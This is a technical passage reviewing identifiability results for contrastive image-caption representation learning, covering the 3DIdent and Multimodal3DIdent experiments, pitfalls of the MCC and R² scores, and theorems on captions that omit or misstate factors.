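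To test whether the encoders respond to style itself, Daunhawer and colleagues shuffled the content among the test cases, so that each case kept its style but received the content of another. They passed these new combinations through the mixing networks and fitted new regressions on the resulting representations. If objects on the left are usually red, for example, the shuffle can put a red object on the right. Since the new content is independent of the style, a regression can predict the style only if the encoder responds to it. For this test they trained the encoders for three million steps, ten times as long as before, so the two halves of the table come from different trained models.

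In the purely causal case, the style score fell from 0.87 to 0.03. The encoders had recovered content, and the earlier regression had inferred style from it. Changing style alone left the representation almost unchanged, so style was not encoded in it.

Style remained at 0.50 when factors were correlated within groups, and at 0.39 with both kinds of dependence. Daunhawer and colleagues expected this, because correlation lowers the effective dimensionality of content. For example, two content factors with a correlation of 0.95 have 97.5% of their variance along one direction. An encoder with one output for each factor can use the second output for the remaining 2.5%, or for a style factor that is often the same in both modalities. The style factor may be easier to learn.

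When variables are correlated only within groups, content and style are already independent, so shuffling the content breaks no link between them. The 0.56 before the swap was therefore already a sign that the encoders responded to style. The block theorem allows correlated content and predicts that encoders at the exact optimum carry no style information. These encoders were trained to minimise the finite-batch loss and evidently did not reach that optimum, even after three million steps.

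With both kinds of dependence, a regression also explained 28% of the variance in the old content, which was not used to generate the new observations. The encoders captured some style, which still contained some information about the old content that had influenced it.

*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (2025) proposes a score, T-MEX, that can separate the two cases without generating new observations. For each factor, T-MEX tests whether the representation still depends on it once all the other factors are known. In the causal case, an encoder of pure content would pass, because style adds no information once the content is known. T-MEX then counts how many of the test results differ from the dependences that the theory predicts. A perfect encoder can still have a positive score, since tests at the 5% level give on average one false positive for every 20 absent dependences. The method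 also requires the true values of all the factors.

### When the scores themselves mislead

In *Who Guards the Guardians?*, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores without training any models. They built representations with known properties directly from the factors and checked whether each score gave the right result.

MCC overstates recovery when factors are correlated. As the correlation approaches one, the MCC of a representation that mixes all the factors generally approaches one too, because each output then correlates with every factor. The rotation in the table of scores above has an MCC of 0.80 when the factors are independent. With the same encoder, this rises to 0.84 at a correlation of 0.9 and to 0.96 at 0.99. Linear R² is correctly 1 throughout, since it measures recovery up to a linear map and a rotation is linear.

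Some versions of MCC also don't penalize missing factors. If the encoder has fewer outputs than there are factors, the version that Joshi and colleagues tested averages over matched pairs only, so an encoder that keeps just one of ten factors scores a perfect 1.0. Its average R² is about 0.1 if the factors are independent, but higher if they are correlated, because the regression predicts the dropped factors from the one that remains. Daunhawer and colleagues ran into the same problem with style.

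MCC can also be too low when a representation spreads each factor over several outputs, because no single output matches the factor well even though no information is lost. With a sine and a cosine output for each factor, MCC was about 0.85, and it fell to about 0.65 with ten outputs per factor. This matters for hue because hue is an angle and needs at least two outputs for similar hues to have similar vectors.

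Even noise can get a high MCC when there are few samples. Joshi and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for random vectors with half as many outputs as samples. This happens because MCC uses the best match for each factor, and among many random outputs, one will correlate with the factor by chance. They call MCC unreliable once the number of outputs exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples, and recommend reporting a random encoder's score alongside every result.

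The recommendation seems sound, but the threshold is less sound. By their approximation, noise scores roughly $\sqrt{2\log m/n}$ for $m$ outputs and $n$ samples, so the score depends on more than the ratio of outputs to samples. Ten outputs and 20 samples give 0.48, whereas 1,000 outputs and 2,000 samples give 0.08. R² on held-out data stayed near zero for noise in all their tests.

These flaws have little effect on the MCC results of Zimmermann and colleagues. Their factors were independent, each encoder had one output per factor, and with ten outputs and a few thousand samples, noise would score only a few percent.

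## Tests on rendered images with generated captions

A renderer is a harder mixing function to undo than the random networks in the simulations. When Zimmermann and colleagues ran a linear regression on the pixels of rendered pictures, it explained only 5% of the factors' variance, compared with 62% to 68% for the simulated observations. If a linear regression can recover the factors from the output of an encoder trained on such pictures, nearly all of that recovery is due to the encoder.

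### One teapot, ten factors

Zimmermann and colleagues used Blender, a 3D graphics program, to make 3DIdent, a dataset of 250,000 pictures. Each shows a coloured teapot above a coloured ground under a coloured spotlight. Ten continuous factors determine the picture: the teapot's three position coordinates and three rotation angles, the hues of the teapot, ground and spotlight, and the spotlight's position. They drew the factors uniformly from a box.

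To make a pair, they drew the partner's factors from the intended distribution, then used the existing picture with the closest factors. The pairs follow the intended distribution only approximately, because the 250,000 pictures cover the ten factors sparsely. A grid with just four values per factor would need more than a million pictures.

The table gives the scores in percent for a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures that it had not seen in training.

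| Changes within pairs | Outputs | Loss suited to | Linear R² | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Box | Normal | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| Normal | Unbounded | Normal | 96.4 | 54.9 |
| Laplace | Box | Normal | 96.9 | 98.4 |
| Normal | Sphere | von Mises-Fisher | 65.7 | 42.4 |
| Image augmentations | Sphere | von Mises-Fisher | 45.5 | 46.3 |

Only the first row meets the assumptions for linear recovery, and its result is close to the 98.7% of a supervised encoder. As in the simulations, the outputs in the next two rows stay linear in the factors, but without the box they no longer correspond to single factors.

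None of the simulations tested the combination in the fourth row, where the factors lie in a box and the outputs lie on a sphere. An affine map sends the straight lines in a box to straight lines, and a sphere contains none, so linear recovery is impossible. This mismatch lowers the score by 31 points. We should also expect it in practice, since CLIP's outputs have length one and there is no reason to think that the positions of real objects lie on a sphere. Using pairs from image augmentations lowers the score by another 20 points.

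### Seven objects with dependent factors

von Kügelgen and colleagues extended the dataset to Causal3DIdent. They added a hare, a dragon, a cow, an armadillo, a horse and a head, and made the object's factors depend on one another and on the surroundings. Rotation depends on the object's class, position depends on class and spotlight position, and the object's hue depends on class and on the hues of ground and spotlight. Hares, for example, tend to blend into their surroundings.

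They made pairs either by changing selected true factors or by augmenting the image, and trained encoders with eight outputs using cosine similarity. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy in the class column (chance is 0.14) and nonlinear R² in the others.

| What changes within a pair | Class | Object position | Spotlight position | Object hue | Spotlight hue | Ground hue | Rotation |
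|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True hues | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.91 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| True positions | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.46 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

The block theorem predicts that encoders discard whatever changes within pairs and keep everything that doesn't. The first prediction mostly holds, but the second often fails. Cropping doesn't change the animal's class, yet the encoder trained on small crops identifies the class no better than chance. It keeps only the hue of the ground, which is apparently enough to match two crops of the same picture. Colour distortion removes that shortcut, and the class score returns to 1.00.

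The encoder trained with both crops and colour distortion scores 0.93 on spotlight position, which von Kügelgen and colleagues drew independently of class. Their conclusion that the two augmentations together isolate class as the only content therefore goes too far.

Augmentations can break the theorem's assumptions. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that colour distortion produces colour combinations that the renderer never would, and that one augmentation can change several factors in a correlated way. Changing the true factors instead avoids these problems, but the encoder still fails to recover some content. Given the distributions in the dataset, class alone explains about 28% of the variance of each rotation angle. The rotation scores of 0.30 and 0.29 are therefore about what an encoder would get if it captured class but not rotation.

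When only positions change, seven content factors remain (class, three hues and three angles), and the encoder's eight outputs should be enough to represent them. But the encoder seems to have kept little besides class and ground hue. These two may already distinguish most pictures in a batch, in which case learning the rest would hardly lower the loss. An earlier layer of the same network retained more, with rotation scores between 0.55 and 0.64.

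The results do not seem limited to rendered scenes. With some caveats, von Kügelgen and colleagues found a similar pattern on MPI3D-real, a set of over a million photographs of objects that a robot arm moves.

### Adding captions

For Multimodal3DIdent, Daunhawer and colleagues kept the renderer and the seven objects and added a program that writes captions. They adapted it from CLEVR, a dataset of rendered scenes with questions about them. The two programs use these factors:

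| Role | Picture | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Shape (7 values), horizontal position (3), vertical position (3) | The same three factors |
| Style | Object colour, a continuous hue | Colour name from one of three palettes |
| Modality-specific | Three rotation angles, position and hue of the spotlight, background hue | One of five phrasings |

One caption reads "A lawn green cow is on the bottom-right of the image." It correctly describes the cow's colour and position but omits the cow's orientation, the spotlight's position and the background colour.

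The palettes contain 10, 148 and 949 colour names. For each caption the program picks a palette at random and uses the name closest to the object's colour, so the same green can have different names in different captions.

However, the block theorem requires captions to get the colour wrong occasionally, and this captioner never does. It only rounds the colour to a name that always fits the picture, so the colour name is closer to content than the label "style" suggests.

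In the main version of the dataset, colour depends on horizontal position. Each of the three positions has its own third of the hue scale, starting with the first third on the left, so position explains 89% of the variance in hue. A high colour score would therefore be weak evidence that a model had recovered colour itself, so Daunhawer and colleagues also made a version in which all factors are independent.

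### What the encoders kept

They trained two encoders on 125,000 image-caption pairs, a ResNet-18 for the images and a four-layer convolutional network for the captions, using the two-way InfoNCE loss with cosine similarity. They varied the encoding size and trained three pairs of encoders for each size. They scored continuous factors with kernel ridge regression and discrete factors by the accuracy of a small neural network.

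Shape and position were easy to predict from the representations unless the encoding size was below three or four. This is consistent with the number of content factors. Cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, so an encoding of size four has three degrees of freedom, one for each content factor.

Encoders with more outputs also encoded colour. In the version with independent factors, colour appeared only at encoding sizes above four. The encoders must have responded to colour itself in that version, because colour could not be predicted from the other factors. The factors specific to the images (rotation, spotlight and background) were mostly absent from the encodings at every size.

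Von Kügelgen and colleagues had seen the same effects of encoding size in simulations with five content factors. When the encoder had one output and the factors were independent, the R² for content was about 0.2, as expected if that output captured one of the five factors. When the encoder had more than five outputs, the extra outputs encoded style.

The caption encodings retained information about phrasing, contrary to the theorem's prediction. A classifier used the encodings to identify which of the five phrasings a caption had, with 48% to 80% accuracy depending on the encoding size, compared with 20% for guessing. An image contains no information about its caption's phrasing, so phrasing cannot help match the two.

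### Why discrete content lets style in

Daunhawer and colleagues attribute the leak to phrasing being discrete, since the theorem assumes continuous factors. They tested this in simulations by making one group of five factors (content, style or modality-specific) discrete at a time, with three to ten values per factor.

When style or modality-specific factors were discrete and content was continuous, the results matched the predictions. The R² for content was at least 0.99, and accuracy on the discrete factors was at chance. A discrete factor is therefore not a problem in itself if the encoder is supposed to discard it.

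When content was discrete, the encoders still captured it well, but they also encoded a good deal of style if each content factor had few values. They encoded considerably less style when the factors had more values. These encoders were trained for three million steps, so too little training is unlikely to be why they encoded style.

Encoders may learn style when content factors have few values because many pairs in a batch then share the same content. Five factors with three values each allow 243 combinations, so each combination occurs about 25 times in a batch of 6,144 pairs. An encoder that represents only content can't tell those 25 pairs apart. Style is usually similar in both members of a pair, so encoding it helps match them and lowers the loss. With ten values per factor, there are 100,000 combinations, and most pairs in a batch have unique content.

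Multimodal3DIdent has only 7 × 3 × 3 = 63 combinations of content, fewer than in the smallest simulation. In a batch of 630 pairs, about ten captions would match each picture's shape and position, and the colour name would help identify the right one. The colour leak is therefore to be expected with these data, whether or not colour depends on position.

This does not explain the result for phrasing, which can't help to pick the right caption. The text encoder may never fully remove phrasing. If captions with the same content get slightly different vectors for each phrasing, the loss hardly rises, but a flexible classifier can detect a consistent difference. An accuracy of 80% would then show that phrasing is detectable, but not that it affects the representation much. Measuring how far the vectors move when only the phrasing changes would test this. So would a simulation in which content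 and modality-specific factors are both discrete, a combination that Daunhawer and colleagues did not try.

### Image pairs with continuous factors

Daunhawer and colleagues also ran a control experiment with no discrete factors. Each pair consists of two pictures of a teapot, one with a rubber surface and the other with a metallic one, so the two mixing functions differ. The teapot's three position coordinates are content, and the hues of the teapot, spotlight and background are style. Rotation affects only one picture, and the spotlight's position affects only the other.

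The encoders recovered position once they had enough outputs, and they discarded style and modality-specific factors at every encoding size. When background hue depended on position, some style could be predicted from the encodings, as expected from that dependence alone.

These results match the theorem better than the image-text results do. The match is even closer than the simulations would suggest, since spare outputs also encoded style there. This may again be because position is continuous. Almost no two teapots in a batch share a position, so position is enough to match the images and colour adds little.

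The control can't prove that discreteness caused the leaks, because it also replaces the captions with pictures and the seven objects with one. A cleaner test would keep the captions and increase the number of positions from three to, say, fifty.

### Choosing the encoding size

The block theorem assumes that the number of content factors is known. Daunhawer and colleagues tried to estimate it without labels from the validation loss, which is the contrastive loss on pairs not used for training. Each added dimension of the encoding should lower the loss substantially while there is still content to encode, and much less after that. A plot of loss against encoding size should therefore have an elbow at the number of content factors.

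In the simulation with independent factors, the bend was clear and at the correct value of five. On the image-text pairs, it was less clear and suggested a value between two and four; the true number of content factors is three. Even a perfectly clear bend would be hard to interpret here, because with cosine similarity three content factors need four outputs. Daunhawer and colleagues call the results promising but say the method needs more work.

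The method depends on a sharp difference between content and style. If the captions almost always give the right colour, colour lowers the loss almost as much as a content factor would, and the bend in the loss curve shifts or disappears. Web captions probably describe many factors with varying reliability, so the curve would likely be smooth, with no obvious bend.

The ViT-B/32 version of CLIP has 512 outputs. Its designers did not choose this number by counting shared factors, and no one has shown that the two are related. Daunhawer and colleagues conclude from their experiments that without a limit on capacity, contrastive training can encode any shared factor, whether or not its value always matches across a pair. For a model with 512 outputs, whether a factor is content or style may therefore matter less than how much it helps to match pairs.

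### A comparison from 2026

*Identifiable Multimodal Causal Representation Learning under Partial Latent Sharing* compares five methods on Multimodal3DIdent. The contrastive method of Daunhawer and colleagues reached an MCC of 0.64 and an R² of 0.33. The multi-view method of Yao and colleagues reached 0.82 and 0.46, and the paper's own method reached 0.81 and 0.50.

The contrastive method's low R² is not necessarily a failure, because a contrastive encoder is supposed to discard rotation, spotlight and background. The paper's own method has to reconstruct the pictures and captions, so it benefits from keeping every factor. An encoder that perfectly recovered three of the picture's ten factors and nothing else would have an average R² of 0.30 over all ten.

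The two scores are also hard to reconcile. If a factor has a correlation of 0.8 with one output, a linear regression on all outputs must explain at least 64% of its variance. An average correlation of 0.81 therefore implies an average R² of at least 0.66 on the same data, but the reported value is 0.50. For the contrastive method, the average R² should be at least 0.41, but the reported value is 0.33. The scores may cover different sets of factors, or the MCC may use rank correlations.

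The comparison also does not test the paper's theorem on component-wise recovery. That theorem requires that no factor be shared by all modalities, but the two modalities in Multimodal3DIdent share shape and position.

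## Captions that omit or alter what the image shows

The program that captioned Multimodal3DIdent described the same four factors every time without error, but people who caption pictures on the web leave out most of what is visible and get some of the rest wrong. In *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) work out what optimal encoders learn from such captions.

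### Selection bias and perturbation bias

Their model starts from semantic factors $s$, which help determine the image and which a caption could describe:

$$x=g_x(s,m_x),\qquad t=g_t(\tilde s_\theta,m_t).$$

The index $\theta$ marks the semantic factors captions mention, and $\tilde s_\theta$ holds the values captions give them. As before, $m_x$ and $m_t$ are the modality-specific factors.

Selection bias means that captions never mention certain factors, and perturbation bias means that they sometimes misstate factors they mention. In each image-caption pair, perturbation gives a random subset of the error-prone factors new values from anywhere in their range, while all other mentioned factors keep the image's values. An error in one factor does not change the others. For example, if a captioner calls a cube a sphere, that mistake does not alter the colour in the caption, even if shape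 influences colour in the scenes.

Suppose the semantic factors are shape, size and colour, so that a picture might show a large red cube. Cai and colleagues' theorem concerns the retained factors, which are the ones the captions always mention and never get wrong.

| Captions mention | Sometimes wrong | Possible caption | Retained factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, size, colour | Nothing | "a large red cube" | Shape, size, colour |
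| Shape, colour | Nothing | "a red cube" | Shape, colour |
| Shape, size, colour | Colour | "a large orange cube" | Shape, size |
| Shape, colour | Colour | "an orange cube" | Shape |

The model requires at least one retained factor, so three factors allow 19 combinations of omissions and errors but only seven sets of retained factors. For example, the last row's result would be the same if the captions also mentioned size but sometimes got it wrong.

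Let $r$ be the vector of retained factors, and let both encoders have as many outputs as $r$ has entries. The theorem states that all encoders that minimise the alignment-entropy objective satisfy, with probability one,

$$f_x(x)=h(r),\qquad f_t(t)=h(r)$$

for a common smooth function $h$. This function is invertible in a neighbourhood of almost every value of $r$, though distant values may share a representation, and the result does not carry over automatically to the minimisers of InfoNCE.

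The semantic factors may depend on each other in any way, provided that none determines another exactly. Unlike the theorems of Daunhawer and colleagues and of Yao and colleagues, the new theorem covers both captions that omit size when size depends on shape and captions that only occasionally get a factor wrong.

### Why the image encoder loses the size

If no caption mentions the cube's size, the optimal image encoder discards it, even though the picture shows it. The objective rewards agreement between an image's vector and its caption's vector. The caption "a red cube" has only one vector, but it can accompany a picture of a large red cube or a small one. At the optimum both pictures match that vector, so they have the same vector.

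The proof turns this into an equation. As in the earlier block theorem, optimal encoders agree on almost every pair. Because the maps are smooth and the densities positive, the composite maps $h_x=f_x\circ g_x$ and $h_t=f_t\circ g_t$ must then satisfy

$$h_x(\text{shape},\text{size},\text{colour},m_x)=h_t(\text{shape},\text{colour},m_t)$$

for all possible values. Size does not appear on the right, so the left side cannot depend on it.

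This holds even if spheres tend to be larger than cubes. A regression can then partly predict size from shape, but it cannot distinguish a small sphere from a large one of the same colour.

As in the earlier theorem, the learned vector does not encode colour if captioners sometimes get it wrong, because the same picture can then appear with "a red cube" or "an orange cube". For several error-prone factors, Cai and colleagues resample one at a time until all have new values. The vector stays the same at each step, so it cannot depend on any of them. The encoders' outputs must also be uniformly distributed, which prevents the encoders from ignoring a retained factor.

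Cai and colleagues assume that a factor is either missing from all captions or present in all of them. Web captions mention colour only some of the time, and Cai and colleagues list this kind of random omission as future work. Their argument seems to extend to it. If even a small share of captions leaves out colour, pictures of every colour can share one of those captions, and exact agreement again requires those pictures to have the same vector. Hardly any factor appears in every web caption, so the image vectors would encode almost nothing. Real encoders have more outputs than this optimum allows and do not reach perfect agreement, so they can gain from encoding a factor that captions mention only sometimes.

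In *Two Effects, One Trigger*, Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) studied this more realistic case with generated pictures of handwritten digits that varied in thickness, swelling, fractures, size and colour. Every caption named the digit. The pictures stayed the same between training runs, but the number of attributes listed in the captions changed. With one attribute per caption, a large blue 1 might be captioned "1-blue" or "1-large". An image encoder cannot predict from the picture which attribute the caption will mention, so it does best by concentrating on what captions usually contain.

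Schrodi and colleagues conclude that this imbalance of information makes models favour objects over attributes, because a caption is more likely to name an object in its picture than an attribute. They also identify the imbalance as the main cause of the modality gap. Yet in their evaluation of existing models, a stronger preference for objects was not by itself associated with worse recognition of attributes. A factor can therefore influence the representation less without disappearing from it, a case the all-or-nothing theorem does not cover.

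### Simulated omissions and errors

Cai and colleagues first tested the theorem with ten normally distributed semantic factors and five modality-specific factors per modality. Random invertible networks produced the observations. In one series of experiments, the "text" depended on between one and ten of the semantic factors. In the other, it depended on all ten, but up to nine of them received random noise with probability 0.75. The encoders had one output per retained factor and were trained for about 100,000 steps on batches of 6,144.

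When the factors were independent, retained factors had an R² close to 1 and omitted factors had an R² close to 0. A further test combined omission and alteration. The text included eight factors, two of which were sometimes altered by noise. The table gives the R² of a nonlinear regression on the image vectors, averaged over three runs.

| Factors | Independent | Dependent |
|---|---|---|
| Six retained | 0.96–0.99 | 0.99 |
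| Two sometimes altered | 0.00 and 0.01 | 0.68 and 0.57 |
| Two omitted | 0.00 and 0.00 | 0.64 and 0.64 |
| Image-specific | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Dependence among the factors can by itself explain the scores of 0.57 to 0.68, so they need not mean that the theorem fails. Cai and colleagues drew the covariances from a Wishart distribution with ten degrees of freedom. With such covariances, six of the factors explain 60% of the variance of any other factor on average. An encoder that captured only the retained factors would therefore have about the same scores. Shuffling the factors, as Daunhawer and colleagues did, would be a more direct test.

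Linear regressions did almost as well as nonlinear ones. The theorem does not predict this, since it allows $h$ to be strongly nonlinear. Cai and colleagues leave the explanation open.

In another test, the text included three factors and the encoders had five outputs. The spare outputs seem to have done little harm, since no omitted factor had an R² above 0.04 when the factors were independent. Cai and colleagues suggest that spare outputs tend to encode noise specific to one modality, but the evidence is weak, because the highest score for such noise was 0.06.

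In the earlier experiments of von Kügelgen and Daunhawer, by contrast, spare outputs did encode style, which helped to match pairs. An omitted factor cannot help because it has no counterpart in the text. The test with spare outputs did not include the factors most likely to be encoded, which are those that the text sometimes alters.

### Photographs and rendered scenes

MPI3D-Complex contains 460,800 photographs of real objects, with seven independent factors that each take a few fixed values. Cai and colleagues treated horizontal and vertical position as image-specific and generated captions from the other five factors: the object's colour, shape and size, the camera height and the background colour. In one series, the captions mentioned between one and five of these factors. In a second series, the captions mentioned all five, but for up to four of them Cai and colleagues replaced the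 value with a random one in 90% of cases.

Cai and colleagues scored discrete factors with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and around 0 for guesses. (It is also abbreviated MCC, but it differs from the mean correlation coefficient.) Retained factors generally scored high, and omitted or altered factors scored low. The pattern therefore also holds for discrete factors, which the theorem does not cover.

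When the captions mentioned only colour, encoders with a single output recovered it poorly, while those with two to four outputs recovered it almost perfectly. The theorem calls for one output, but these encoders were trained with cosine similarity, which reduces a single output to its sign, and two signs cannot represent four colours. The extra outputs did not noticeably improve the prediction of factors the captions omitted.

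The third experiment used newly rendered Causal3DIdent scenes, 80,000 of them for training. Rotation was image-specific, and the other seven factors were semantic: the object's shape, horizontal and vertical position and colour, the spotlight's position and colour, and the background colour. Some of these depend on others by a known formula. For example, the object's colour is

$$\text{colour}=\tfrac16(\text{horizontal}+\text{vertical})+\tfrac13u,$$

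where both positions take the values 0, 1 and 2, and $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1.

When the captions mentioned only shape, only shape was predictable from the image vectors. When they also mentioned horizontal position, colour became partly predictable, although no caption mentioned it. According to the formula, horizontal position alone explains 40% of the variance in colour and both positions together explain 80%, which is the size of the effect for an encoder that captures only retained factors. Similarly, mentioning the spotlight's position made the spotlight and background colours more predictable.

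When captions mentioned a random colour, a regression on representations that captured the two positions could still partly predict the object's true colour, which depends on those positions. It could not predict the colour in the caption, which no longer depended on them.

The text encoders retained some information about phrasing, as they had on Multimodal3DIdent. The rotation angles, which affect only the image, had low scores.

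These experiments support the claim about omitted factors better than the claim about errors. According to the theorem, the encoders lose an error-prone factor however rare the errors are, but in the tests errors were very common. The simulated text gave the exact value of such a factor only a quarter of the time. In the photograph captions, the factor was correct in 33% to 55% of cases, hardly more often than a random guess would be. For the rendered scenes, the program replaced the value every time, so the caption contained no more information about the factor than if it had omitted it. A test with errors in about 5% of captions would show whether occasional mistakes matter in practice. The colour leak on Multimodal3DIdent suggests that encoders with spare outputs would keep a factor that captions usually get right.

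### Concepts that web captions rarely mention

Cai and colleagues also examined two OpenCLIP models, open versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, a set of 400 million image-text pairs from the web. They chose 146 concepts in 15 groups, such as animals, textures and emotions, and measured how often the captions mention each concept or a synonym. On average, a colour such as "red" appears in 2.16% of captions, an object such as "chair" in 1.63%, a post-processing effect such as "sepia" in 0.0118%, and a stereotype in 0.0003%.

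They then collected up to 200 Flickr photographs per concept and had the models choose the best-fitting concept name within each group. Both models did better on animals and objects than on emotions and character traits, which captions rarely mention.

In slides from November 2025, Cai and colleagues reported a strong correlation between caption coverage and performance and called selection bias a primary factor in the quality of representations. In the current version of the paper, they instead call the comparison descriptive, because the groups also differ in how common the concepts are, how hard they are to see and how well the prompts suit them. This caution is justified because the trait group includes "cheater" and "deserving", which are hard to show in a photograph, and has only 15 to 29 pictures per concept, compared with 65 to 124 for animals.

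If a model fails to match photographs of nervous people with the word "nervous", the image encoder may have discarded the relevant detail, or the text encoder may have learned a poor vector for a rare word. Training a linear probe on the image vectors alone could help distinguish these explanations, as could retraining a model on the same pictures with fuller captions.

### Missing detail or useful invariance

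Researchers disagree about whether to treat misaligned captions as a defect. Some filter or rewrite them because they give the model weak or misleading supervision. Others point out that CLIP learned from noisy captions and is unusually robust. Cai and colleagues argue that it depends on the task.

If a later task requires an object's size, captions that omit size are harmful. Collecting more captions of the same kind doesn't help, because the optimum depends on the captions' content, not their number. The theorem therefore implies that complete and consistent captions are better for general-purpose models. In the simulations, regressions on targets that depended on three to nine of the factors improved as the text included more of those factors.

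Omitting a factor from captions can help when the factor is irrelevant to the task and its distribution changes after training. To test this, Cai and colleagues trained classifiers on labels that depended only on the first five simulated factors. They then distorted the ninth and tenth factors and added extreme values. Classifiers did better on the distorted data when the text had omitted or altered a suitable set of factors. Unlike someone who captions photographs for a general-purpose model, the experimenters knew in advance which factors would shift and that the labels did not depend on them.

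The slides make a stronger claim, that omitting sensitive or stereotypical concepts from captions can "provably prevent" a model from encoding them. The theorem supports this only in a narrow sense. It rules out a direct response to the omitted factor, but a classifier can still infer that factor from retained ones, just as it could predict up to 80% of the variance in colour from position. The current version of the paper says that omission alone does not keep an attribute out of later predictions.

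The idea of removing unwanted variation through text predates the theorem. *CLAP* (Cai, Liu and colleagues, 2023) applied the content-style result of von Kügelgen and colleagues to a pretrained CLIP model. That result requires augmentations to change every style factor. Cropping and recolouring cannot turn a photograph of a dog into a sketch, but it is easy to change the text from "a photo of a dog" to "a sketch of a dog".

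The method, whose name stands for "contrastive learning with augmented prompts", leaves CLIP's encoders unchanged and trains a small network on top of the text encoder. The contrastive loss pulls together the vectors of prompts that name the same class in different styles. The network initially passes CLIP's vectors through almost unchanged, so training starts from CLIP's representation rather than a random one. After training, the same network also processes the image vectors.

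For comparison, the researchers trained a version on images. They combined ten colours, three sizes, eight image types and two art styles into 480 prompts per class, generated one picture from each prompt with Stable Diffusion, and made pairs by cropping the pictures and distorting their colours. They report that their methods improved classification with few or no labelled examples and made it more robust to perturbations. Visualisations of the image features suggest that the text version focuses more on the object.

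The transfer from text to images relies on both encoders arranging concepts in similar ways, and Schrodi and colleagues give some reason to doubt that they do. For five sets of image classes, they ranked each class's nearest neighbours by image vectors and again by text vectors. In CLIP, the two rankings ordered about half of all pairs of neighbours differently on four of the sets, as unrelated rankings would. On the fifth, the ten classes of CIFAR-10, they differed on 34% of pairs. The classification gains indicate that the transfer still works to some extent, but they do not show that the network isolates content in the image vectors.

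The model behind CLAP assumes that content influences style and that the same split between them applies to all data. The 2025 theorem is more general because it lets the factors influence each other in any direction, and the captions determine which factors the encoders retain. The theorem also applies to CLIP's original training, where omissions have more lasting effects. A network like CLAP's can discard colour for one task while the underlying CLIP model keeps it for another, such as telling bird species apart. If CLIP's own training captions had led the image encoder to discard colour, no network on top of it could recover it.

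## Three or more modalities and the recovery of modality-specific factors

A factor that captions leave out may still affect another modality. Suppose a robot arm presses on each object in our scenes and records the location and force of contact. The recording depends on the object's position, which the caption might omit. With three modalities, we can contrast the picture with either the caption or the recording, and each contrast keeps a different set of factors.

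### What each set of modalities shares

Take four factors and suppose that each modality depends on three of them:

| | Shape | Colour | Position | Hardness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Caption ("a soft red cube") | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Touch recording | yes | no | yes | yes |

Yao and colleagues extend the two-modality block theorem to any number of views. Their objective sums the distances between all pairs of representations and subtracts the entropy of each. If each encoder has as many outputs as there are factors common to all views, the optimal encoders recover exactly those factors, as a block.

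Contrasting picture and caption therefore recovers shape and colour together. Picture and touch give shape and position, and caption and touch give shape and hardness. All three share only shape, so encoders with one output isolate it up to a one-dimensional distortion.

We can also isolate shape by intersecting two blocks. Let $u=h_1(\text{shape, colour})$ be the picture's representation from the first contrast and $v=h_2(\text{shape, position})$ its representation from the second. We then treat $u$ and $v as two new views and train another pair of encoders on them, with one output each. The new views share only shape, so by the same theorem these encoders recover shape, even if the factors depend on one another. We can compute both $u$ and $v$ from the same picture, so the second step needs only pictures, and we never need a picture, a caption and a touch recording of the same object.

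To isolate colour, we must remove shape from the block of shape and colour. Yao and colleagues show that this is possible if the two are independent. We look for an output that is independent of shape but, together with shape, determines the whole block. For each shape, this output must be an increasing or decreasing function of colour, and its distribution must be the same for all shapes. By continuity, it must then be the same function of colour for every shape. Position and hardness can be isolated in the same way, so all four factors in this example can be recovered separately. If spheres are red more often than cubes, the method instead finds the percentile of an object's colour among objects of the same shape.

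Yao and colleagues state this complement rule for blocks of any size, relying on an earlier proof by Lyu and colleagues. But when two or more factors remain, independence is not enough to recover them. Suppose colour and glossiness remain after removing shape, and both are normally distributed with equal variance. We can rotate this pair by an angle that depends on shape. The rotated pair has the same distribution for every shape, so it is still independent of shape, and the rotation loses no information. A model with the rotated factors fits the data equally well and satisfies all the assumptions, so no method can tell which factors are the true ones. The rule for merging two blocks has the same problem because its proof uses the complement rule.

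Intersections cannot separate factors that affect exactly the same modalities. Three modalities have only four combinations of two or more, so intersections give at most four groups of shared factors, however many factors there are. In the main example of Yao and colleagues, which has four views and six factors, two factors affect every view, so no intersection separates them.

### One encoder per modality

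Training separate encoders for every set of views quickly becomes impractical as the number of views grows. With ten views, each view belongs to 511 sets of two or more. Yao and colleagues avoid this by using one encoder per view and applying a different mask to its output for each set.

In our example, the picture's encoder has three outputs. One mask selects two outputs to compare with the caption, and another selects two to compare with touch. The masks must therefore share at least one output, which can encode only shape. If they shared both, two outputs would encode only shape and the encoder would lose information. The other output in the caption's mask may still mix colour with shape, so the masks alone do not isolate colour.

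In simulations with four views and independent factors, the R² was close to 1 for the factors a set of views shared and close to 0 for the others. Yao and colleagues also trained encoders on pairs of images that differed in some factors, and evaluated them with a disentanglement score that reaches 1 only if each output encodes a single factor. Their method scored 0.42 on photographs from MPI3D and 0.30 on 3DIdent, compared with 0.11 and 0.09 for Ada-GVAE, an older method that reconstructs the images. These scores are a clear improvement but still far from component-wise recovery.

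A third experiment used two pictures and a caption from Multimodal3DIdent. A single training run reproduced the earlier results for both image pairs and image-caption pairs. In the main version, however, the researchers gave the method as input the factors that each set of views shared.

The guarantee depends mainly on the views agreeing exactly on the factors they share. In theory, we could check this by finding the largest encoding size at which the objective reaches zero, which would equal the number of shared factors. With real data and finite training, the objective never quite reaches zero, so we could not tell exact agreement from close agreement.

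### Keeping what contrast discards

Contrast discards lighting, which affects only the picture, and adding modalities does not help unless one of them also depends on the lighting.

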